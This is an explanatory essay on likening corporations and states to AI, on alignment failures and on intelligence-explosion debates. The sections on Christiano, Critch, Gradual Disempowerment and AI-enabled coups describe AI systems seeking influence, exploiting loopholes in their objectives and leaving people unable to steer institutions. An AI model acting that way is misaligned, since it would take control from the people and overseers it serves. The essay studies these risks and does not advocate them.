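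Regulatory lag means that laws come too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, but Stross thought it would have been useful in 1993 or 1996. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that the web went through five years of change every year. By that measure, the rule was 75 to 90 years late. This part of the speech depends most directly on the word "slow", because if legislators can't keep up with companies that work at human speed, they should find it even harder to keep up with software.

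Stross concluded that large companies had captured democratic institutions, and explained the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election largely as protests against this. People have proposed many other causes for those votes, including immigration, and he offered no way to separate their effects.

For software, he drew a lesson about business models. He thought the worst mistake had been to pay for the web through advertising from 1995 onwards, because this rewarded companies for holding people's attention whether or not it did them any good. He expected machine learning to make these companies better at holding attention. He also warned about addictive apps, faked videos, and phone apps that could help a mob find its victims, none of which requires a machine with a will of its own.

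### What Doctorow added

On 29 December, Doctorow recommended the speech on Boing Boing and shortened Stross's phrase to "slow AIs". He also wrote that he, Chiang and Stross all believed that business leaders were projecting fears of "the businesses they nominally command" onto computers. In the published text, Stross says only that Elon Musk, who had warned about paperclip maximizers, was "curiously mirror-blind" because he failed to see that his own companies resembled them. The idea that business leaders fear their own companies and blame computers is closer to what Doctorow had argued in 2015.

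The stronger claim, about motives, explains the fear in only some of the people who held it. In his 2015 essay, Doctorow himself names the physicist Stephen Hawking alongside Musk as someone who had issued panicked warnings, and Hawking had no company of his own to fear. Wiener and Good also wrote about machines that might escape control decades before there were any technology billionaires.

The two novelists also disagreed about advertising. Doctorow argued on Boing Boing that a web funded by tiny payments would have gone wrong in much the same way, because companies would have competed for those payments as ruthlessly as they did for attention. He blamed financial deregulation, which had made growth the highest virtue. When Stross put the text of his speech online, he included a note saying that Doctorow was "entirely right about this" but that it was hard to say which had come first.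 If Doctorow is right, changing how a slow AI earns its money does little good as long as it faces the same pressure to grow.

### How the phrase changed as it spread

The phrase spread quickly among bloggers. MetaFilter users were discussing Stross's text by 2 January 2018. The blogger Tim Boucher later remembered the idea as "slow-motion AIs" and paired it with Chiang's essay. Academic writers such as Kuipers and List more often came to the comparison in other ways.

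Some writers dropped Stross's qualifications. Mishra, who credits Stross, wrote in January 2025 that a corporation will destroy forests, manipulate politics and exploit workers because these actions serve its "single-minded purpose", and that corporations have "slipped the leash of their creators". Mishra omits Stross's point that companies can have several agendas, as well as his example of seat belts. Mishra's version is easier to remember, but it does not account for the evidence that companies respond to laws.

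The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, applied the phrase to bureaucracies and markets as well as companies. He probably took it directly from Stross, because Equitable Growth's Must-Read series recommended Stross's speech and DeLong wrote most of the notices in that series. His examples include the bureaucracy of the Holocaust, the American army's use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam, and the financial system that turned people's homes into securities. He thinks people caught in such systems often become powerless. He draws on Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of language models with such systems.

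O'Reilly had already called markets a rogue AI, so DeLong was widening Stross's phrase more than the idea. The wider meaning covers very different cases. American commanders in Vietnam chose a poor measure of success and their subordinates pursued it, which resembles a badly specified goal in an AI system. The officials who organized the Holocaust were doing what their leaders wanted, which fits Weber's description of a bureaucracy as a machine that works for whoever controls it, but is a poor example of a system that has escaped control. A market has no goal of its own. DeLong's examples all involve people who are helpless inside a system, whereas Stross's definition depends on a company pursuing revenue.

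Colonial companies came into the discussion mainly through people other than Stross. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, between Stross's two dates, but he mentioned trade empires and colonial invaders only in a list of subjects he had skipped. In 2010, a reader of Futurismic had already answered "Invaders from Mars" by citing "John Company", the East India Company's nickname, as evidence that the problem was old. Runciman later counted colonial exploitation among the results of the age of states and corporations.

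The East India Company is a better example of a dangerous corporation than Tesla, because it had its own army and ruled millions of people, and Parliament was slow to supervise it. It is less clearly an example of a single artificial mind, because its officials in India made private fortunes and the directors in London had limited control over them. Letters took months to reach London, so employees sometimes started wars before the directors knew about them.

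## Companies and states as precedents for the alignment problem

Stross and Doctorow used the comparison to turn attention away from AI and towards companies. Some scientists who worry about AI use it to make the danger easier to see. They argue that people have already built powerful agents and failed to give them quite the right goals, and should therefore expect the same trouble with machines. Since 2016, other writers have gone further and described how AI could weaken people's control over existing companies and states.

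### Hillis and hybrid superintelligences

Daniel Hillis wrote a chapter for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection in which scientists responded to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He took up Wiener's remark about machines of flesh and blood and added that such machines also contain telephones, databases and computer networks. He therefore called corporations and nation states "hybrid superintelligences" and wrote that they "have their own emergent goals". Such goals arise from the interaction of many people and rules without anyone choosing them. Hillis insisted that phrases such as "what China wants" are not metaphors.

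In *Emergences*, a talk from the same year, Hillis (2019) gave the example of Facebook. Nobody there decided to help conspiracy theorists find one another, but the business model had that effect. This looks more like a side effect than a goal, since there is no sign that Facebook would work to restore the conspiracy groups if they went away. Attracting users' attention is a better candidate for a goal, but managers chose that one.

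Hillis also argued that no individual can control a large organization. He relied on the strong version of Ashby's law, under which a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls. This argument makes control sound harder than it often is, because a court can dissolve a company without understanding its operations, although steering one in detail is much harder.

Hillis's point about computers is stronger. Employees could once decide not to apply a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but as companies write their policies into software, employees may be unable to make an exception even if they want to. If Hillis is right, organizations are losing the rule-bending that sociologists such as Gouldner observed, and are becoming more like machines. He also thought large companies had struggled to hold together before information technology. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected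 that the East India Company had its own information technology, since it trained clerks to write and calculate in a uniform way so that one could replace another. The change computers brought is therefore probably one of degree.

Hillis wanted people to practise on companies first, by designing something like the laws of robotics into them, and said "That ought to be an easier job." His argument depends almost entirely on this comparison, because corporations are his evidence that powerful artificial agents drift away from their makers' intentions. In his 2015 essay, he predicted that thinking machines would be "like that, only more so". But he also wrote there that organizations still serve people, imperfectly, and that billions could not eat without them. Taken alone, his precedent suggests that AI will serve people badly in some respects, a much less severe outcome than extinction.

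### Russell and Bengio on bad objectives

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Kuipers drew on, prefers a narrower example. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said in a *Financial Times* column by John Thornhill, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He said that people gave the industry a fixed objective, to maximize its profit, "and it has won". He described it as a machine with human components that had outwitted the rest of humanity.

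An invented example shows how a fixed objective goes wrong. Suppose an oil company that produces *q* units earns a profit of 10*q* − *q*², and each unit causes 4 in damage to other people. Profit is highest at *q* = 5, where the company earns 25 and causes 20 in damage, for a net benefit of 5. At *q* = 3 it would earn 21, but the damage would fall to 12 and the net benefit would rise to 9. The company chooses 5 because its objective does not include the damage. A tax of 4 per unit corrects this, since the company then maximizes 6*q* − *q*² and chooses 3.

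The correction works only if the company can't block the tax, which is why Russell's word "outwitted" matters. Oil companies have lobbied against climate policy, but drivers and householders also wanted cheap fuel, and many voters dislike carbon taxes for their own reasons. Governments also own some of the largest producers, so the industry is hardly a single agent with a single instruction.

Russell returned to the subject in his BBC Reith Lectures. According to a summary on a socialist website, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he thought it silly to blame corporations for maximizing profit because "we’re the ones who wrote the rules", and he wanted to change those rules. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the fossil fuel industry has won. If it had, people could no longer change the rules, even though they wrote them.

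Russell's main argument relies little on the comparison. The oil industry serves as an illustration, and none of the argument's premises depend on it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the argument without that example. It describes a standard model of AI in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell argues that, outside a laboratory or a board game, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. A competent machine with a flawed objective would then be enough to cause a catastrophe, as with the paperclip maximizer. The essay mentions corporations as agents only in a list that also includes thermostats.

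His solution also has no obvious counterpart in company law. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off, because a person who reaches for the switch probably has information it lacks. A company can survey its customers, but it is hard to see how a legislature could write this uncertainty into a company's constitution.

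In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, uses companies to answer the objection that a superhuman AI would understand human values, so telling it not to harm anyone would be enough. He replies that understanding what people want is different from doing it, and that conveying intentions is difficult even among humans. Societies have tried to do it through legal systems, he writes, "with corporations finding loopholes all the time". He then cites Russell's example of fossil fuel companies, so Russell's influence on him is documented.

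In another essay from 2023, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio describes corporations as a special kind of artificial intelligence with people as its cogs. Society wants them to provide useful things without doing harm, but it gives them an instruction that is easier to measure, to maximize profit within the law. Bengio uses the comparison to support one step of a longer argument, that clever agents exploit the gap between the letter of an instruction and its intent. Corporate use of loopholes is good evidence for that step, but weaker evidence of how far a machine would go, because most companies that legally avoid one tax still pay the others. Despite the comparison, Bengio thinks the safest course is to have the most powerful AI systems controlled by international organizations that serve no single company or country.

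### Runciman's first handover

Runciman devotes the whole of *The Handover* to the comparison, but he claims less for it than Hillis does. He asks whether Hobbes's state is a robot, an algorithm or, as Dyson suggested, something like an artificial brain, and concludes that it is an artificial agent. "The state is no smarter than the rest of us," he writes. It is powerful because it can act on a scale no person can match, and it keeps working even when a fool is in charge. Runciman calls this "superagency".

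His version is easier to defend than Hillis's because he does not have to show that a government thinks better than its ministers. But it is a less direct precedent for superintelligence, because people who worry about AI mostly fear machines that can outthink them, and a state that is stronger than people but not smarter has never posed that problem.

Runciman likens the state to general AI, which could take on any task, and the corporation to narrow AI, which does one kind of job. A state has to respond to an invasion, an epidemic or a bank collapse whether or not its founders planned for it, whereas a brewery can limit itself to making beer. The comparison is loose because corporations can also take on different kinds of work. Amazon expanded from selling books to renting out computers, most modern companies may enter any lawful business, and the East India Company governed territory.

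Runciman argues that when people earlier handed control to states and corporations, this brought both wealth and war. It also affects what comes next, because these older artificial agents built AI and already dominate the world it is entering. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (Lewis and Runciman 2023), he argued that a brilliant idea does not take over anything until somebody builds a corporate structure around it. His example was Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon when the idea of selling books by post was about a century old.

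Runciman therefore expects states and companies to fight over who controls AI, and he worries even more that they might cooperate with the machines and leave people out. He thinks choosing the human over the artificial would be a mistake, because individuals alone will have little power over the outcome. He asks instead which of these agents "gives us the best chance of still being us".

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected to this kind of argument four years before the book appeared, in the discussion after Hillis's talk. She credited Runciman with the historical comparison and found it convincing. But she pointed out that people had become healthier and had fewer accidents since industrialization, and she saw no reason in principle why the goals of corporations had to conflict with those of individuals. Hillis answered that it depended on the balance of power, which technology might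 now be tipping towards large organizations.

Gopnik's evidence counts against the idea that artificial agents always harm people, but it concerns averages, and the victims of colonial rule did not share equally in the gains. Rising life expectancy also does not measure the risk of rare disasters. Since the Cold War, states have held enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities, but health statistics would not reflect that danger unless the weapons were used.

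It is also unclear how much of the improvement to credit to states and corporations. Runciman says only that they "facilitated" it, and he lists the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck among the other explanations people give. If medicine caused most of the improvement, the precedent is weaker, although public authorities laid the sewers and paid for many of the vaccinations.

### From comparison to cause

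Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) goes beyond precedent by describing how companies might become disconnected from what people want. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football practice. The company pursues profit, but human wishes influence it at every point.

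The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change makes financial sense. Next, an automated investment fund buys the company's shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing and even spread into space without benefiting anyone.

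Alexander saw a difficulty in his own story. Every company should ultimately serve some human demand, because the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on. He thought a closed loop could form by accident if one company made mining robots from steel and sold them for more steel, while another used the robots to mine it. He also suggested that a long chain could drift, with each company slightly misreading what its customers wanted. If each of 100 layers of companies preserved 99 percent of the purpose passed to it, only about 37 percent of the original would remain at the top. These invented figures illustrate how small errors could add up, though real errors might cancel out.

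One of Alexander's commenters replied that billions of human consumers could not disappear from the economy, and that companies could automate only as fast as people put machines in charge. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it. His example of a leaderless company was an investment fund called the DAO. Soon afterward, in June 2016, an attacker exploited its code and drained about a third of its money. Most users of the underlying network then agreed to rewrite the records and undo the theft, which gave a reason to doubt that such companies are beyond human control.

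Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a less obvious failure in "What failure looks like" (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, he argued, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make investors feel influential than to give them influence. As systems get better at pursuing measurable goals, their results diverge from what people care about. Companies would still report profits but increasingly earn them by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano also described a more violent possibility, in which some systems learn to seek influence for themselves and fail together during a crisis such as a war.

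In Christiano's scenario, companies do what they have long done, but with better tools. This makes the scenario more plausible than one in which motives suddenly change, but one can also reply that people have noticed bad measures before and replaced them.

In 2021 Andrew Critch, who worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, shifted attention from single systems to the way many systems interact. In his "production web" scenario, companies automate their management because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until no person understands the web well enough to redirect it. They eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

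Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it leads to much the same result whoever carries it out. In the production web, for example, a company that slowed down would lose its customers to a competitor. Christiano replied that he saw the story mostly as a failure of alignment, since AI managers that truly served their owners would help them avoid such an outcome. They disagree about whether owners who see the danger and have loyal AI advisers could still fail to coordinate. Fishing fleets have exhausted stocks that every captain wanted to preserve, which suggests that they could, though governments have sometimes prevented this with quotas.

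### Institutions that no longer need people

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, combines these ideas into a general account of how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and protesting, and these systems can't neglect people too badly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences. If AI can do all of this work more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, and people find it harder to steer them because less depends on human cooperation.

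The process could begin with an ordinary haulage firm replacing its dispatchers, and then its drivers, with AI because its rivals have done so and charge less. Its customers would be pleased. Once most companies had made similar choices, wages would make up a small part of national income. Ordinary people would have less to spend, and producing things for them would become less profitable than producing for other companies and the owners of capital.

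A government that once got most of its revenue from workers now gets it from a few companies that run AI systems, so it loses less if its citizens are poor or badly educated, and more if those companies move abroad. A general strike would no longer stop the ports. Software has also replaced many of the clerks and police officers who might once have refused an unjust order. Elections continue, but ministers have fewer practical reasons to fear the public.

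Meanwhile, AI systems produce much of the news, entertainment and companionship, and whatever holds people's attention spreads. Some of this material presents human managers as slow and dangerous, which benefits the companies that sell AI replacements. Voters become more willing to let machines run hospitals and courts, which leads to further automation. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy, culture and the state can now correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry or a newspaper exposes a minister. AI could weaken all three at once, leaving none able to correct the others.

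This argument no longer depends on whether a company is an AI. It would hold even if Jensen and Meckling were right that a firm is only a meeting point for contracts, because the contracts would involve fewer people. It is also a reply to Gopnik's point about rising health. Institutions may have treated people well in the past two centuries partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. If so, their good record is little evidence of how they would treat people when they don't need such workers.

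The best historical test comes from states that live on oil and so need little tax from their citizens. In a 2001 study, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after governments took control of their oil from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously while giving them little say. The evidence gives some support to the claim about political power, but losing power does not always mean becoming poor. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they test only part of the argument.

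### Objections and replies

Many readers thought that solving the alignment problem would also solve this one. If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully pursued their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a faithful system serves whoever operates it. An AI loyal to the haulage firm's managers will help them automate, because they want the firm to survive. An adviser can tell a dismissed driver exactly what is happening and still be unable to restore his bargaining power. The reply is convincing about the driver, but less so about voters, who would still have a majority and could act on good advice while their votes counted.

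Others expected one institution to make up for another's failure. In a February 2025 post, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", Kulveit compared this to a shell game, in which the pea always seems to be under a different shell. Someone who accepts that the economy might stop serving people says that the state will redistribute the wealth. If asked why the state would do so, they appeal to public opinion, and if asked about public opinion, they return to the state or the market. Kulveit is right that each answer needs its own defense. However, institutions do restrain one another, and his comparison does not show that they would all fail together.

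A further objection is that particular people would gain power, rather than everyone losing it. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a leader with loyal AI systems could take over a country because he would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in "Capital in the 22nd Century", published that December, that if machines replaced labour completely, wealth would concentrate among those who already owned capital unless governments taxed it heavily. Both essays accept that people lose power when nobody needs their work. They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about who gains it, and this affects the remedy. Taxes and checks on leaders can deal with a small group of owners or plotters, but would do less against competition that also puts pressure on the owners.

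The central step also has support within the AI industry. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract might fail without that need. Democracies still spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, and this offers some reassurance. But retired people vote in large numbers, earned their pensions by working, and have children and grandchildren who expect the same treatment. A country where hardly anyone of any age had paid work would be a much harder test of the social contract.

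## The argument that civilization is already superintelligent

The comparison with companies also enters arguments about how fast AI will improve. Many AI risk proponents fear that AI systems will improve themselves in an intelligence explosion. Some sceptics reply that companies, and civilization as a whole, have been improving themselves for centuries without exploding. Their argument has four premises:

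1. Large organizations, and civilization as a whole, can already do intellectual work that no individual could do.
2. They already use this ability to improve their own tools and methods, including the ones they think with.
3. The result has been steady growth, not an explosion.
4. An AI that improved itself would face the same obstacles.

If all four claims are true, self-improving AI should also bring steady growth. Cosma Shalizi would dispute the third, since he thinks the singularity has already happened, but most of the debate has been about the fourth.

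### Hanson, Benthall, Naam and Chollet

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. In the debate, later published as a book, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for money, saying it has found a set of tools that improve one another so well that it will soon outproduce everybody else. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because tools normally improve through the efforts of many firms that trade with and copy one another. He had the same doubt about a lone AI project.

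Hanson thought that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, and that machine intelligence might do so again, with output doubling in weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, rather than one machine to outgrow the rest.

In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012), Sebastian Benthall addressed AI risk proponents on their forum, LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had told him that organizations were not superintelligent because they don't usually beat the best individuals at tasks like composing music or proving theorems, and because their members' brains have to fit inside skulls. Benthall replied that an organization with no interest in music doesn't need to compose, and that it can buy warehouses full of computers and pay for AI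 research. He concluded that many organizations are already smarter than people and are trying to become smarter, so anyone who fears superintelligence should worry about organizations with inhuman motives. Despite its title, the post supports only the first two premises and gives no reason why organizations should keep improving slowly.

The novelist Ramez Naam gave the best-known example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Intel used the brains of tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. Chips improved impressively, but the time they took to double in power stayed roughly constant. Naam first published the post on Stross's blog, and Hertling (2014) had replied to it by February 2014 in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam introduced his superhuman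 entities with the sentence "We call them corporations", which had appeared about three years earlier in *The UFAI among us*. He may have read that post, but he doesn't cite it, and two people could easily have come up with the same short sentence.

Naam also gave a mathematical reason for doubt, which assumes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much work in the same time, but with that work it can build a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 percent. The next gain is about 19 percent, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence levels off at twice that of the first AI.

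This ceiling exists only if each AI starts its design from scratch and has the same amount of time. Suppose instead that research accumulates, and that an AI does as many units of work a year as its level. If reaching level 10 takes 100 units in total and reaching level 11 takes 121, the step from 10 to 11 takes 21 units, or about two years. The step from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years. Intelligence would keep growing linearly without a ceiling, which is still far from an explosion.

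François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made the broadest version of the argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. He expected little from an exceptional brain in a computer because, he argued, people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He thought civilization would eventually build superhuman AI, but that no single AI could then build a greater one by itself. He called scientific progress "measurably linear" and argued that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000.

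These writers disagree about what would hold AI back. Hanson expects ideas to spread to competitors, Naam expects design problems to get harder, and Chollet thinks a mind's surroundings limit what it can do. An AI might overcome one of these obstacles and still be held back by the others.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds so well that it far outperforms any existing mind or group in many general fields.

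By this definition, no existing civilization can be a collective superintelligence, because it would have to outperform itself. This only slightly weakens the sceptics' argument, which relies on the weaker claim that organizations outperform individuals. Bostrom also allowed that present-day humanity comes close to superintelligence compared with humanity in the last ice age.

His distinction is a more serious problem for the claim that AI would face the same obstacles. AISafety.info notes that corporations come closest to the collective form. A company can hire more people, but it can't make them think a thousand times faster or give them ideas no human brain could hold. An AI that gained speed or quality would improve in ways that no company has. A commenter on a copy of AISafety.info's article replied that a clever enough structure might make many ordinary minds work like one greater mind.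 This is possible in principle, but the commenter gave no example of a company that had done it.

### Yudkowsky on companies and chimpanzees

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated essay by Yudkowsky, accepts that Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on the parts at once. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* adds that share prices often rise when a company corrects a mistake that investors had recognised for years, such as keeping its chief executive.

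Given these examples, the first premise holds only for work that people can divide. Yudkowsky also disputes the second premise, arguing that people do most of a company's thinking and the company can't redesign their brains. Intel, for example, improved its computers but not its engineers' minds. Few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suspects this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

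He argues that an AI could rewrite the methods it thinks with and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. The second advantage is not automatic, since the teams of language models that Kim and colleagues tested did worse at planning than single models.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). He often asked whether Chollet's reasoning would also apply to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its surroundings too, and the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but people still reached the Moon. The range of ability within one species is therefore weak evidence of what a different kind of mind could do.

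Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists at all, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods can learn more of them than others. His example was Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

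(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73 percent. But if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only learns that heads come up a third of the time, while a person soon predicts every toss. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than a person in the same way that a person is more general than Laplace's rule.

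Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, to dispute the idea that only a civilization can make great advances. In 2017 the program taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries. This disproves any general rule that one system can't outdo civilization. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a program can play millions of Go games against itself and know for certain who won, whereas a researcher may have to pay for a large experiment and wait for the result. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, guessing that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold.

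He also pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, so self-improving systems are not limited to linear progress. He is right, but growth of a few percent a year is still steady in the sense the sceptics care about. He broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a unified AI to have that problem.

### Miles's team of a thousand

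In the 2018 AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles tried to work out how much smarter a group can be than its members. Specialists can combine their skills, so a team of rocket engineers knows more than any one person. But this broadens the team's abilities without making them much stronger in any one field.

For tasks that can't be divided, such as thinking of a strategy, Miles imagined a group in which everybody makes a suggestion and the group keeps the best one. Each person's ideas have an average quality of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. By his figures, the best of two ideas averages about 107, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 135. These figures are too low, since a standard deviation of 20 implies averages of about 111, 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds, because going from a hundred people to a thousand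 adds only about 15 points, and even seven billion people would reach only about 228.

Miles thought the model overestimated companies. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, when colleagues often think alike, and that the group can recognise the best idea. In 2016 an earlier version of AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that an expert commentator thought was a mistake. A manager would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it.

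Miles also distinguished how much work a system finishes in a given time from how quickly it reacts. A parcel of computer disks can carry more data per day than a slow internet connection, but the first byte takes days to arrive. Companies similarly get through a lot of work but can't react faster than their members can think, which Miles believes is a large part of why governments can control them. An AI could both get through a lot of work and react quickly, so it is doubtful that steady growth in companies is a guide to AI, though a fast AI would still have to wait for slow experiments.

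### What experiments with groups have found

Both Yudkowsky and Miles cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, faced "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people online. Four young experts suggested moves, and participants discussed them on a forum and voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky concluded that one talented brain can beat thousands of times as much brain matter.

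Kasparov's game against the World is limited evidence, because it was a single game, Kasparov could read the World's discussion, and a vote is a crude way to organize a team. The World also played far better than its average member could have, which suggests that organized people perform well above their own average, but not necessarily above the best individual.

Anita Woolley and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2010. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40 percent of the variation. This collective intelligence was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members or to that of the smartest member. Groups did better when members shared speaking turns more equally and were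 good at reading emotions from faces.

Later researchers disputed this. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson also reanalysed existing data that year and found only weak support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others responded in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and reported that the way members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

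If Woolley's side is right, better organization can make a group smarter without changing its members, which supports the sceptics' second premise. But if Bates and Gupta are right, a group is about as smart as the people in it. The experiments used small groups, so they provide little evidence about organizations as large as a carmaker.

The physicists Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. A commenter on Benthall's post cited this research as a reason not to compare organizations with AI, and another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A third argued that computers can share some kinds of work, such as running a search engine, with very little loss, so an AI spread over many machines might not slow down as a company does.

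### Why Intel did not explode

The best evidence for steady growth comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They divided the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while each researcher's contribution to growth had fallen by a factor of 41.

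Intel and its rivals therefore kept up a constant pace by hiring ever more people, even though their tools kept improving. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers, but if the researchers were programs, chips twice as powerful could run about twice as many of them. That is far more than the extra 15 percent needed, so the doublings would come faster and faster.

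This calculation is crude because it assumes that factories and experiments, the kind of bottleneck Chollet had in mind, could keep up. But it shows why Intel is a poor test of the fourth premise. In a company, self-improvement depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances in AI. A company with AI systems of the same ability could run thousands or millions of copies of them.

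### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have begun to produce direct evidence, because their models now help build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, and people supervised the work. The company had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

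That finding may already be out of date. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post promoting an advocacy group's video, Leighton Woodhouse writes that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, has also examined Anthropic's progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because METR relied on private data and Anthropic's own measure of ability.

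However, AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. In his September 2026 guest post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Feedback sustains itself, roughly, if each gain produces another of the same size. On Naam's estimate, a gain of 10 points would produce only 1 or 2 more, and those would produce a fraction of a point, for a total of about 11 to 12.5. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

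The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably in 2023 to producing major research results about three years later. His comparison has the same weakness as the one with Go, since a computer can check many proofs with little computation but can't test a new training method without running it. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field.

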